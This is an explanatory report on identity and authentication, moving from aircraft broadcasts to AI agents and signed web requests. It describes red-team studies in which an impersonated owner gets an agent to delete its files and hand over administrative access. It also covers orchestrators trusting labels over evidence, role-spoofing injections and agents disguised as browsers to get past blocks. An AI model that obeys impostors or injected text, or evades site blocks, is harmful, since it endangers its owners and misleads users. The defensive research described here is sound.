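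The estimated cost depends on the aircraft. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, said that a private pilot with a phone or tablet needs only a headset and a receiver for a few hundred dollars. For an airliner such as an Airbus A320neo, Aviation Today's *Global Avionics Round-Up from Aircraft Value News (AVN)* (2026) gives a price of $50,000 to $150,000, and sometimes double that for larger jets. The FAA expected an airliner's broadcasting equipment to cost roughly the same in 2010. Air Data News' *Deadly Washington midair collision sparks dispute between FAA and NTSB* also gives $50,000 as the lowest price. Price is not an absolute barrier, since American Airlines has voluntarily fitted more than 300 aircraft.

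If Congress passes the bill and nobody extends the deadline, receivers will become compulsory 23 years after the NTSB first asked for them, and only after a fatal accident. Owners have less reason to buy authentication. A pilot who buys a receiver can see nearby aircraft the same day, because they are already broadcasting. The first owner to buy a transponder that signs its messages gains almost nothing until others can check the signatures, so airlines are unlikely to adopt authentication on their own the way American did with receivers.

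The 2031 deadline could still make authentication cheaper. Owners will be opening up their avionics anyway, and a receiver that can decode the overlay need not cost much more if the manufacturer designs it that way from the start. But Walsh's account of the deal mentions no such requirement. Receivers installed in 2031 that can't decode the overlay would be new and, like the transponders of 2020, expensive to replace.

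## Experiments in which AI agents trust a displayed name

When an aircraft's collision-avoidance unit accepts an unauthenticated message, it follows a rule that engineers wrote in advance, but an AI agent often has no such rule. It infers from the wording who probably sent the message and how far to obey it. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on agent security, agents often identify one another from conversational context and role descriptions, which an impostor can imitate. Several experiments published in 2026 tested what agents do when the name or the wording is false.

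### An impostor with the owner's name

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a small group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat services, email, files and a command line. Each had its own virtual machine and an owner, the person who set up the agent and controlled its permissions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could edit the text files that held their instructions and memories, and there were no limits on the tools they could use.

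Ash, a Kimi agent owned by someone called Chris, talked to people on Discord, a chat service where users can change their display name but not their account number. In one case, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to deal with the researcher any further and referred them to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to Chris and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account number hadn't changed, and refused.

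The researcher, still using the name Chris, opened a new private channel with Ash. Nothing from the earlier exchange carried over, so Ash had neither its own warning nor the number to compare. It accepted the name and the tone of the messages as sufficient proof of identity. On the impostor's instructions, it started to shut down its system, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and handed over administrative access.

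Even in the first channel, Ash had not really checked who Chris was. The account number showed only that this was the person Ash had already refused, and Ash could tell that without knowing Chris's number. An impostor with a new account might have got through there too.

This is a case study and gives no failure rate. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, and Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt. The method worked again after the two weeks were over, when a researcher posed as Chris in the same way and told Ash that a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts, and within minutes other participants were asking about it.

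Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions, so the agent can check it in every channel. They call this a partial remedy because it depends on Discord. An agent that also works through email and other services may have no comparable number to check there.

A number also identifies an account, which someone can steal. In another case, a researcher emailed two of the Claude agents, claimed to be their owner Andy, and warned them that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking the Discord account whether it still belonged to Andy, and a thief would also have said yes. Each agent took the other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same account. They also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, which would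 have left a real owner with no way to regain access.

### Labels that decide which agent does the work

Names also matter when agents direct other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a job and gives the parts to sub-agents. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUSTFORK, a test of whether an orchestrator gives control to the sub-agent with the best evidence or the one with the best label.

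In each of the 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator has four sub-agents. It can't change files itself, so it must choose a sub-agent for every change. One sub-agent has private instructions to ignore risks, to pursue an attacker's aim or to win as much control as it can. The other three serve the user. In one scenario, the user asks for more disk space, and the installed cleaning tool has a script that deletes far more than it should.

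The orchestrator sees a roster that labels each sub-agent, depending on the task, with its model's name, its tier (top or cheap), or whether it belongs to the same family as the orchestrator. In different runs, Mao and colleagues hid the labels, showed the true ones or swapped them. They tested eight models as orchestrators on three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for 16 combinations. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid. Another model scored the runs, and on a sample of 96 it agreed with human experts about the main failure 92.7% of the time.

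In that failure, the orchestrator acts on the risky sub-agent's advice even though another sub-agent has contradicted it. Its rate averaged 72% across the 16 combinations, ranging from 48% to 100%.

The 72% average covers only the minority of runs in which contradicting evidence arrived. When the orchestrator could consult as few sub-agents as it liked, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any answer. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which a sub-agent kept control after evidence had contradicted it. If the average measures the same event, it is based on roughly a thousand runs, and the 100% for one of the Kimi models may be based on very few.

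Reversing the family labels, so that relatives appeared as outsiders and outsiders as relatives, had the largest effect. It raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's answer from 25.9% to 74.6%. The effect on the user's files was smaller. The risky answer determined what was done to them in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1% with true labels.

The label may not account for the whole increase. Mao and colleagues designed the test so that a label could change while the model behind it stayed the same, but in the paired examples they print, the models assigned to the four sub-agents also change. The lower figure is also odd, because one of the three consultation rules required the orchestrator to consult all four sub-agents. If each rule covered a third of the tasks, the orchestrator should have obtained the risky answer in at least a third of them.

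When all four sub-agents were consulted and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was also available in 84% of tasks, but it decided the outcome in only 25%. The risk spread further in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterward.

### Three defences

Mao and colleagues then tried three defences, using only one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. They hid the labels, or had software confirm that each sub-agent really ran the model on its label, or forced a fresh check of the evidence before any change. They scored each on eight measures, of which the harm left at the end of the task (from 0 to 100) matters most to a user:

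| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels confirmed | Check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Mao and colleagues recommend hiding the labels, which improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of measure and harness. The clearest gain was that the orchestrator missed fewer security risks. But hiding the labels reduced the final harm only under OpenClaw. Differences of about a point may be noise, so it is safest to conclude that none of the defences reliably reduced the final harm.

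Confirming the labels raised the final harm under all three harnesses, though hardly at all under OpenClaw. The confirmation was accurate, but the danger came from the sub-agent's private instructions, which a true model name does not reveal. Mao and colleagues think the confirmation made the label more persuasive. Forcing a check helped on most measures under two harnesses. Under OpenCode, it also increased the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

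### Inserted text that passes for the user

An impostor may not need an account, because an agent that reads web pages and email for its user takes in text that strangers wrote. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text can pass for a new message from the user, which the paper calls role spoofing.

A model might refuse an inserted request because it recognises the trick, or because it would refuse the same request from anybody. To separate the two, the researchers measured each model twice on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks for testing attacks on agents. In the control, the real user asked for the attacker's task. In the test, the same request arrived inside a tool result, in text that imitated the style and layout of a user's message. A ratio of test compliance to control compliance near 100%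 means the model obeyed the inserted request about as often as the real user's.

| Model, from most to least easily fooled | Ratio | Complied when inserted text asked | Complied when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
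| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The researchers also built a simpler test in which the user's tasks and the attacker's came from the same pool. Five of the six models tested followed the inserted request at least 98% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it 72.5% of the time.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because the inserted text reached the model exactly as written. With AgentDojo's normal formatting of tool results, the attack failed on Claude Opus 5 but still worked on GPT-5.4 86.6% as often as a real request. With another common format, it worked on Opus 5 again, at 83.6%. The way a program formats outside text therefore affects whether the attack works, but how much it protects a model is hard to predict.

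Retraining reliably protected the model only against the kind of imitation used in training. Before training, the open model Qwen3.5-27B attributed text to the wrong sender whenever the style or the layout was misleading. After training against imitated style, it got every new example of that kind right, but it got every example in its own layout wrong and only 36.2% of those in other layouts right. After training against imitated layout, it got every example with a new layout right but was still misled by every imitation of style.

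A second mitigation monitors the model's internal activity. The software that runs a model always has a record of which text came from the user and which came from a tool. Edelman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from the internal activity whether the model is treating each piece of text as tool output. The software can raise an alarm if the estimate doesn't match its record. On the two open models they tested, the probe detected more than 99% of the successful attacks with no false alarms.

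This result is strong but narrow. The probe can't catch an inserted instruction that persuades the model without posing as the user, and only someone with access to the model's internals can run it. Asking the model who had sent a passage also worked perfectly at first. But when the inserted text told the model how to answer that question, one model caught almost none of the attacks and the other caught a quarter.

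### Why a model can't tell from the text

A language model receives its instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Software puts markers between the parts to show where each came from. The model has to learn what the markers mean, and in ordinary training data a passage's style nearly always indicates the same source as its markers.

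In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model identifies the source of a text by its markers or its style. They trained probes on identical passages that differed only in their markers, so the probes could not learn from style. In a short conversation about gardening, the probes gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being its own reasoning with the correct markers, 83% without markers, and 85% when markers labelled the whole conversation as a user's message. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak private files, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about the source to 70% where they measured the most.

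Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Shapira and colleagues call it a structural feature of these systems, because instructions and data reach the model in the same form, and they conclude that no agent can reliably authenticate an instruction. Edelman and colleagues point out that the model receives the information it needs. The real markers can't occur inside a web page or an email, because the software converts any imitation into ordinary tokens. A model could therefore always find the source of a text by looking back to the last real marker. Edelman and colleagues proved that a very small network can do this, and they think models fail because they learn other rules that work equally well on the training data. They accept that future training may remove role spoofing, but expect that adding examples of known attacks would be a brittle fix.

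Edelman and colleagues have the better argument about markers, but markers solve only part of the problem. A marker shows that a message came through the user's channel. It doesn't show who was typing, and Ash's impostor wrote through an ordinary chat channel that anyone on the server could open. What remains is a question of evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much the text can contribute:

odds that it is the owner, after reading = odds before reading × P(text | owner) / P(text | impostor)

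The fraction compares how likely the owner is to write this text with how likely an impostor is. It is about 1 when the impostor can write anything the owner would. If one in twenty people who open a private chat as Chris is an impostor, the chance that the sender is an impostor is still one in twenty after a convincing message. Careful reading can expose a clumsy impostor, but not a skilled one.

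A password agreed in advance would change the fraction, because an impostor couldn't supply it. But the agent would have to keep the password from everyone who asked for it. One agent in Shapira and colleagues' study refused to give out a social security number, then forwarded the whole email thread that contained it.

### What a check outside the model can fix

Ordinary software can compare the account number with a list before a message reaches the model, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to trust the sender. OpenClaw has such a list, but for a time it had the same weakness as Ash. NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, records that versions before 2026.5.7 matched Discord users by their changeable display names, so an outsider could take a listed name and gain that person's access. GitLab's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via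 actor.name display name spoofing* describes the same mistake in an optional OpenClaw add-on for another chat service. Both flaws were in ordinary code that compared the wrong field, with no language model involved.

Programmers can fix this mistake for all users at once. According to OpenClaw's *Discord access control*, current versions turn off name matching by default, and the setting that turns it back on has "dangerously" in its name. By default, the software also blocks private messages from strangers until the owner's side has paired with them. These defaults would probably have kept the impostor's private messages from reaching Ash.

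Outside software can also limit the effects of a mistaken belief. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) persuaded three of five chatbots that a user was their developer. When asked whether this changed anything, two of them answered that the user had gained no new access, and the third still refused to hand over passwords and server details. Ash had an unrestricted command line, so nothing stopped it from acting on its belief about Chris and deleting its files.

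Checking the sender of a message can't establish that the message is true. *PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, gives the example of one agent asking another to refund $120 on an order. A signature would prove which agent sent the request, but "a lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." In PCM, agents hold no signing keys. Their tool calls pass through a separate service that they can't control, which signs a record of what happened. A receiving agent can then check a claim about a past action against the record.

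An account check also wouldn't stop a stranger's instructions from reaching Ash in material it reads for a genuine user. If Chris himself asks Ash to summarise a web page, his account number is correct, but the page can still contain such instructions. Software can limit what Ash may do while reading such pages, for example by requiring approval for deletions, but it can't decide for Ash whether a sentence on the page is worth acting on.

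### Whether more capable models judge identity better

A natural objection is that all this will pass as models improve. The experiments that compare models give it some support.

Abbas and Xu told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user had helped to develop them, and all five replied that they couldn't verify this. They then asked each model to devise a test. Claude refused because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that knowledge doesn't prove identity. The other three wrote questions, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although Abbas and Xu had prepared the answers without any inside information. Llama 3.2, the only model they ran on their own computer, then claimed that it could see hidden details of its own system, and some of the details it gave were false. The comparison covers five models and one line of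 questioning, and it doesn't show whether the differences came from general ability or from what each company trained its model to refuse.

TRUSTFORK, a larger test, includes a stronger and a cheaper model from each of four developers, which gives eight pairs across the three harnesses. In all eight, the stronger model was less likely to trust a displayed identity over the evidence, and it left less harm at the end. But the main failure was acting on advice that another sub-agent had contradicted, and the stronger model did better on that in only five of the eight pairs. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best orchestrator under OpenCode, still failed in 48.6% of the OpenCode runs with contradicted advice.

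The results on role spoofing support the objection least. Claude Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.8, but its ratio was 103.6%, compared with 63.1% for Opus 4.8. (Edelman and colleagues attribute the excess over 100% to chance.) Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 5 carried out fewer of the attacker's tasks than most of the other models, but only because it was also the most likely to refuse when the real user asked.

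A model's ability seems to help most when the message contains something to reason about, such as a circular test or advice that contradicts the evidence. It can't help when the owner and an impostor would send the same words. The best response in Abbas and Xu's experiment was Claude's refusal to run the test. Developers can train models to refuse like this, but a real developer or owner then needs another way to prove who they are.

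## Signed web requests from AI agents

Ash, the agent that deleted its own files for an impostor, had little more than a displayed name to identify the requester by. A website visited by an AI agent has much the same problem at first, because the sender writes the whole request, including the name in it. But the site can use ordinary software to check the sender, and site owners were checking automated visitors long before AI agents existed.

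### Names, addresses and habits

Every web request begins with headers, lines of text that describe the request and its sender. A program gives its own name in one of them, the user-agent string. When ChatGPT fetches a page to answer a user's question, for example, the string includes ChatGPT-User. A site owner can search the logs for that name and limit or block requests that carry it.

The user-agent string identifies a program without authenticating it, since any program can send any name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out a second weakness. An agent running inside a Chrome-like browser may have to name that browser to get pages that display properly, even if its operator wants to name the agent too.

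Network addresses are harder to fake, because the site sends its reply to the address given in the request. Some AI companies publish the addresses their agents use, so a site can check whether a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User really comes from OpenAI. But small operators usually rent servers from cloud providers, whose addresses also serve other customers. Buying their own block of addresses is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

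An address also reveals little about an agent that runs on its user's laptop, because the request comes from the user's home connection. Requests from some agents in data centres also appear to come from homes. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, found that only 1–2% of the addresses used by the cloud versions of two agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, belonged to known data centres. Both companies advertise that they can route traffic through household connections.

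The remaining method is fingerprinting, which recognises a program by traits its makers didn't intend to reveal, such as the order of its headers or the way it moves the mouse. It needs no cooperation from the agent, but any software update can change the traits, and the identification is always a guess.

Sites can also use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary.

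### What 30 agents disclosed

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the makers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025.

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publish a stable name and address ranges | 7 |
| Present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, from home or local addresses | 6 |
| No documented default practice of disclosing that they are AI | 21 |
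| No clear statement on robots.txt, human-verification tests or other web conduct | 16 |
| Sign their web requests | 1 |

The rows overlap. The 21 figure covers disclosure to people the agent talks to as well as to websites. Staufer and colleagues read documents and didn't test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their makers wrote down. Thirteen of the 30 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, and these mostly leave disclosure to the customer. The six that pass as Chrome are the clearest evidence of a problem, because a site can't identify them by name or address.

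The only agent that signed its requests was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. A few months later, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) still listed four well-known agents that did not: Browser Use, Skyvern, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's own Atlas. OpenAI probably signed for ChatGPT Agent but not Atlas because ChatGPT Agent runs on OpenAI's servers, where the private key can stay secret. Atlas runs on customers' computers, and anyone could try to extract a key stored there.

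### How Web Bot Auth works

The signing method, Web Bot Auth, lets automated visitors sign their web requests using HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an existing IETF standard for signing chosen parts of a web message. Suppose the travel company's booking agent uses Web Bot Auth to visit the hotel's website.

1. The travel company makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a small file, the key directory, at a fixed place on its own website.
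2. Before sending a request, the agent's software lists the parts to sign. These must include either the hotel's domain name or the full address of the page, and the location of the key directory. The list also has the times when the signature was made and when it expires, and a short code that identifies the key.
3. The software signs these parts with the private key. It adds three headers to the request: the signature, the list of what the signature covers, and the location of the directory.
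4. If the hotel's server doesn't have the key yet, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection. The website's ordinary certificate shows that the file really came from the travel company's domain.
5. The server checks the signature against the request it received and makes sure that the signature hasn't expired.

The hotel and the travel company don't need any earlier contact. They also don't need a new authority to issue certificates, because the web's existing certificates already link domains to servers. Creating such an authority is one of the hardest parts of the proposals for aircraft. A web request also has ample room for a signature that would fill ten aircraft messages.

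The signature stays with the request as it passes through other systems. Many sites sit behind a content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that receives their traffic first and filters it. The CDN can check signatures for thousands of sites, and the draft calls for it to keep the headers so that the site can repeat the check. The data that volunteers upload to flight-tracking sites usually can't be rechecked in this way.

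### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody holding the travel company's private key signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether the site should allow the request.

The domain name often supplies some of what is missing. If the hotel knows the travel company's domain, the signature connects the request to a business it can telephone. If the domain is unfamiliar, the hotel learns only that the request comes from the same party as last week's, which is enough to build a record of that party's conduct. An operator with a bad record can register a new domain and start again. The draft isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

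A signature also doesn't show that a customer approved the booking or which copy of the agent sent the request. Showing approval requires separate credentials, and identifying the copy requires identifiers for individual agents. The signature stays valid even if prompt injection has misled the agent.

The minimum signature can cover only the hotel's domain name. It then remains valid for any page and any action on that site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. Somebody who obtained a signed request for room prices could reuse its signature on a request to cancel a booking. Encryption protects requests in transit, but a compromised server or a careless intermediary could still expose one. Operators can also sign the page address and the type of action. To protect the content they submit, such as the details in a booking form, they have to add a digest,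 a short code computed from that content. The draft requires none of this, partly because most automated requests only read pages. A hotel that takes bookings from agents should ask for the fuller signature, and the draft gives sites a standard way to do so.

Stolen keys are a similar problem. The travel company can delete a stolen key from its directory, but a site that has stored a copy will keep accepting it until the copy expires. In the draft's example directory, copies expire after a day. There is no message for warning sites sooner.

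### Standing and use

The IETF formed a working group for this purpose on 23 October 2025 (IETF, *Web Bot Auth*). The group planned to submit an authentication standard for approval by April 2026, but it formally adopted the present document only on 1 September (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). The document is a working-group draft and not yet a standard, though it has more official standing than the individual draft on aircraft signatures. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

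Companies began using the method before the IETF finished it, and Meunier and Major note that some still send a header in an older format. For checking signatures, Wang and colleagues name two bot-detection vendors, DataDome and HUMAN. In *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, Elimelech (2026) adds Akamai and Amazon's web firewall, and lists OpenAI as a user. There is far more evidence of companies preparing to check signatures than of agents sending them. A site that installs the check today will find that most agents don't sign their requests.

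### Recognising agents that don't declare themselves

Sites fall back on fingerprinting for those agents. Three research groups tested fingerprinting in 2026 by building their own websites and sending agents to them.

Wang and colleagues recorded 1,000 visits by each of seven agents and 546 visits by 56 students. The visitors booked a flight, shopped, or replied to a forum post. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's identifications that are correct with the share of cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Browser settings such as screen size and fonts gave a score of 0.82. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements gave 0.999, and combining them with browser settings gave 1. Mouse movements were especially revealing because the agents' pointers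 jumped straight to each target, while people's moved across the screen.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three conventional crawlers, which are programs that collect pages by following links. Request timing identified the visitor correctly 85.7% of the time, headers 82.0% and encryption setup 76.7%. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost identical on these signals, and neither headers nor encryption setup ever identified Gemini correctly. Behaviour on the page identified all the agents and people correctly.

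Fayolle and colleagues collected 1,383 visits from six agents, older automation tools and people. Using only what a site can observe in a single visit, without watching behaviour, they too could tell every agent from people and from the other agents. Settings advertised as making an agent stealthier often made it easier to detect.

All three tests were easier than real conditions. The classifiers were tested on agents they had been trained on, mostly on the same pages. When Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a task that wasn't in its training data, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, though adding browser settings kept it above 0.93. The human participants were also a narrow group. To protect privacy, Kang and colleagues had participants use the researchers' laptop, so a classifier that recognised "people" from network traits may partly have recognised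 that laptop. Fayolle and colleagues used only themselves as participants, on two computers.

These methods also take time. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' combined score was a little above 0.6. Wang and colleagues' best classifier needed about a minute to reach its full accuracy, while most of the agents finished a task within three minutes. A shop could use a result that arrives this late to stop a purchase, but not to decide whether to show the first page.

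On a site with few agents, even a small error rate would mean that many of the flagged visitors are people. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 visitors are agents, and that a classifier catches all of them but also flags 1% of the 980 people. About a third of the roughly 30 visitors it flags are human. The site also has to record everyone's typing and mouse movements to find the agents, which is a considerable loss of privacy for the human visitors.

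The defences that sites use did worse than the researchers' classifiers. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The tools fully blocked only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot, so Wang and colleagues think it was blocked because it had identified itself. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, when running one model, got past every defence, including puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human.

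### What declaring costs

The treatment of Manus raises the question of why any operator would declare an agent. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray measured the disadvantage of declaring one for *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026). They started with a list of the 10,000 most popular web domains and got usable results from 4,705 sites. Their program requested each page under 15 declared identities and as the Chrome browser, within a minute or two and from the same university connection. For nearly all the identities, it changed only the user-agent string.

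Pages also change between visits as headlines and advertisements rotate. The program therefore fetched every page three times as Chrome, and the researchers counted only differences larger than this normal variation. They used one of the Chrome visits to test for false alarms.

| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (false-alarm test) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
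| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI | 26.2% | 4.3% |

About one site in five refused a visitor that called itself a well-known AI agent, and 98.6% of the refusals recurred four or five days later. The refusal rate varied with the visitor's location and the site's popularity. In tests from a data centre in Australia, 11.9% of home pages refused ChatGPT-User. Among less popular sites, 8–11% refused agents that fetch pages on request.

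A refusal also affects the agent's user. When Chen and colleagues gave six AI models the refusal page in place of the real one, the models' answers differed materially from those based on the real page in nearly every case, even after allowing for normal variation. If the agent doesn't mention the refusal, the user may not know that anything is missing.

Chen and colleagues conclude that companies with their own IP addresses lose little access when their agents declare who they are, while everyone else loses much more. As evidence, they had Anthropic's real page-fetching service request 180 pages that their imitation of it had been refused. The real service sends the same name, but from Anthropic's published IP addresses. It received 77% of the pages and skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out, and sites blocked 2%.

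This shows that most of these sites refuse the unproven name, not the agent. But the researchers' program was an impostor, since it used names that belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and sites that turned it away were doing what a careful site should. An honest small operator would use its own name, so the nearest match in the table is the unknown research bot, which 5.7% of sites refused. Far fewer than one site in five would therefore probably refuse an honest newcomer, at least until its name becomes known. The refusal rate depends heavily on which company filters the site's traffic. Sites behind Akamai refused the unknown bot 32% of the time, and those behind Cloudflare only 0.9%.

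Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests but didn't test them. Signing would let an operator prove its identity without owning addresses. Anthropic's service got through with an established name and known addresses, and a signature from an unfamiliar domain would give a site much less reason to trust the visitor. Signatures would help a small operator prove that nobody else is using its name, but the operator would still have to earn a reputation.

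The operator also can't easily find out the rules in advance. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Of the refusals of agents that fetch pages on request, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt allowed those agents. Of the sites whose robots.txt excluded such an agent, 62% served it anyway.

### Pages written for agents only

A site that recognises an agent can also show it a different page. This is called cloaking, and spammers have long used it to deceive search engines. A person who clicked on a search result could see that the page was not what the search engine had indexed, but someone who asks an agent to read a page usually sees only the agent's answer.

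Chen and colleagues found that sites altered pages for AI visitors much less often than they refused them. Between 3% and 5% of sites altered the page for AI names, but most of these did much the same for the unknown bot, typically sending a simpler version. Only four sites sent AI visitors text that was addressed to AI systems and withheld from browsers. In three cases the text was harmless, such as notes for coding agents in technical documentation. The fourth site, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to every AI visitor, but not in the page it sent to ordinary browsers and Google's search crawler. Chen and colleagues connect this with an August 2026 report about Time magazine.

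Sites more often steer agents openly. About 17% of the domains publish a file called llms.txt, meant as a guide for AI models, and at roughly 70 sites the file includes instructions on how to describe the company or which products to recommend. Leaving such an instruction in place raised the share of answers that followed it by about seven percentage points. Warning the model that the text was untrusted hardly reduced this effect.

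Signatures don't solve this problem and could make it slightly worse. A signature identifies the agent to the site, but the agent still can't tell from it whether it received the same page as everyone else, and a site that is certain of its visitor can tailor a page more safely. Chen and colleagues could observe only one company's verified service, so they may have missed pages served only to other companies' services. They suggest that AI companies also fetch pages as an ordinary browser and flag any text that only the agent received, which would require the companies to make some undeclared visits.

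### The dispute over Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, publishes a name for its crawler and another for the program that fetches pages at a user's request. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers that posed as ordinary browsers to get around blocks. This disguise can give an operator access to pages that would otherwise be refused. When Chen and colleagues' program identified itself as Chrome, 61% of the refusals it had met under AI names disappeared.

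According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity's defence is that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch something for a user, so rules written for crawlers don't apply. In a similar dispute in 2025, Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site.

The comparison with a human assistant is reasonable for Comet, which runs on the customer's own computer and follows the customer's instructions. Nobody expects a person to announce that they are shopping for a friend. But the comparison doesn't excuse changing names after a refusal, because a shop that has turned an assistant away hasn't agreed to admit them under another name. The disagreement is about whether an agent is a tool, like a browser, or a visitor in its own right, and technical standards can't settle that. Cloudflare has a stake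 in the dispute, because it sells bot blocking, runs a system that charges crawlers for access and helped to write Web Bot Auth. However, Chen and colleagues' independent measurements also show the incentive it described.

### Whether declaration should be compulsory

The main argument for legally requiring AI agents to identify themselves is that the voluntary system rewards those that don't. Manus identified itself and was blocked, while six agents that Cloudflare's tools didn't recognise got through. Honest companies lose access that less honest competitors keep, so competition pushes them all to disguise their agents as Chrome. A legal duty would remove that advantage, at least among companies within reach of a regulator. It would also give sites better information for planning capacity, counting readers and deciding whom to admit. Staufer and colleagues think voluntary reporting is insufficient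 and that governments may need to set requirements, although they had safety testing in mind as well as identity.

The most obvious objection to a duty to sign is that fraudsters would ignore it and their requests would look like everyone else's. If nearly all real aircraft signed their broadcasts, a missing signature would be suspicious. The web can't reach that level of signing, because people's browsers don't sign requests under Web Bot Auth and nobody proposes that they should. Meunier and Major state that a site can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature, and that the draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned visitors differently.

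A requirement to identify themselves would also bind agents while leaving sites free to refuse them or change what they read. A few intermediaries would hold much of that power. The IETF working group's charter already warns that the group's methods can burden both bots and websites, and tells the group to avoid architectural bottlenecks. Someone who relies on an agent because a site is hard to use without one would be worse off if the agent had to identify itself and the site then refused it.

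It is also unclear which software the duty would cover. Staufer and colleagues found that a single product can range from answering one question at a time to working alone for long periods. A browser that fills in one form for its user and a service that visits a thousand shops overnight could both count as agents.

Privacy is the strongest objection to signing requests from agents that run on a person's own computer. A key shared by every copy of the agent would soon leak, and a separate key for each customer would let every site recognise that customer, much as a fixed address lets anyone follow a private aircraft. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals for this reason.

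These objections matter much less for an agent that a company runs on its own servers. The company can keep its key safe, the signature identifies the company and not the customer, and a regulator knows whom to fine. A rule that applied only to such services and required them to sign their requests would have a good chance of working. Requiring only a name would add little, because sites already receive names without proof, and many respond by turning the visitor away.

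## Agent Cards, identifiers and registries

A signed web request identifies a company's domain but not which of its agents sent the request. It is also less useful to an agent choosing an unfamiliar agent for a job. Agents that deal with each other need their own names, and somebody has to vouch for those names.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which tell agents apart within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A hotel can use only a global identifier, which the travel company may translate into a local one to find the agent in its own records.

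### The proposal of 2024

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving every instance of an AI system its own ID. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. They chose such a small unit because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example when an attacker has hijacked one of them.

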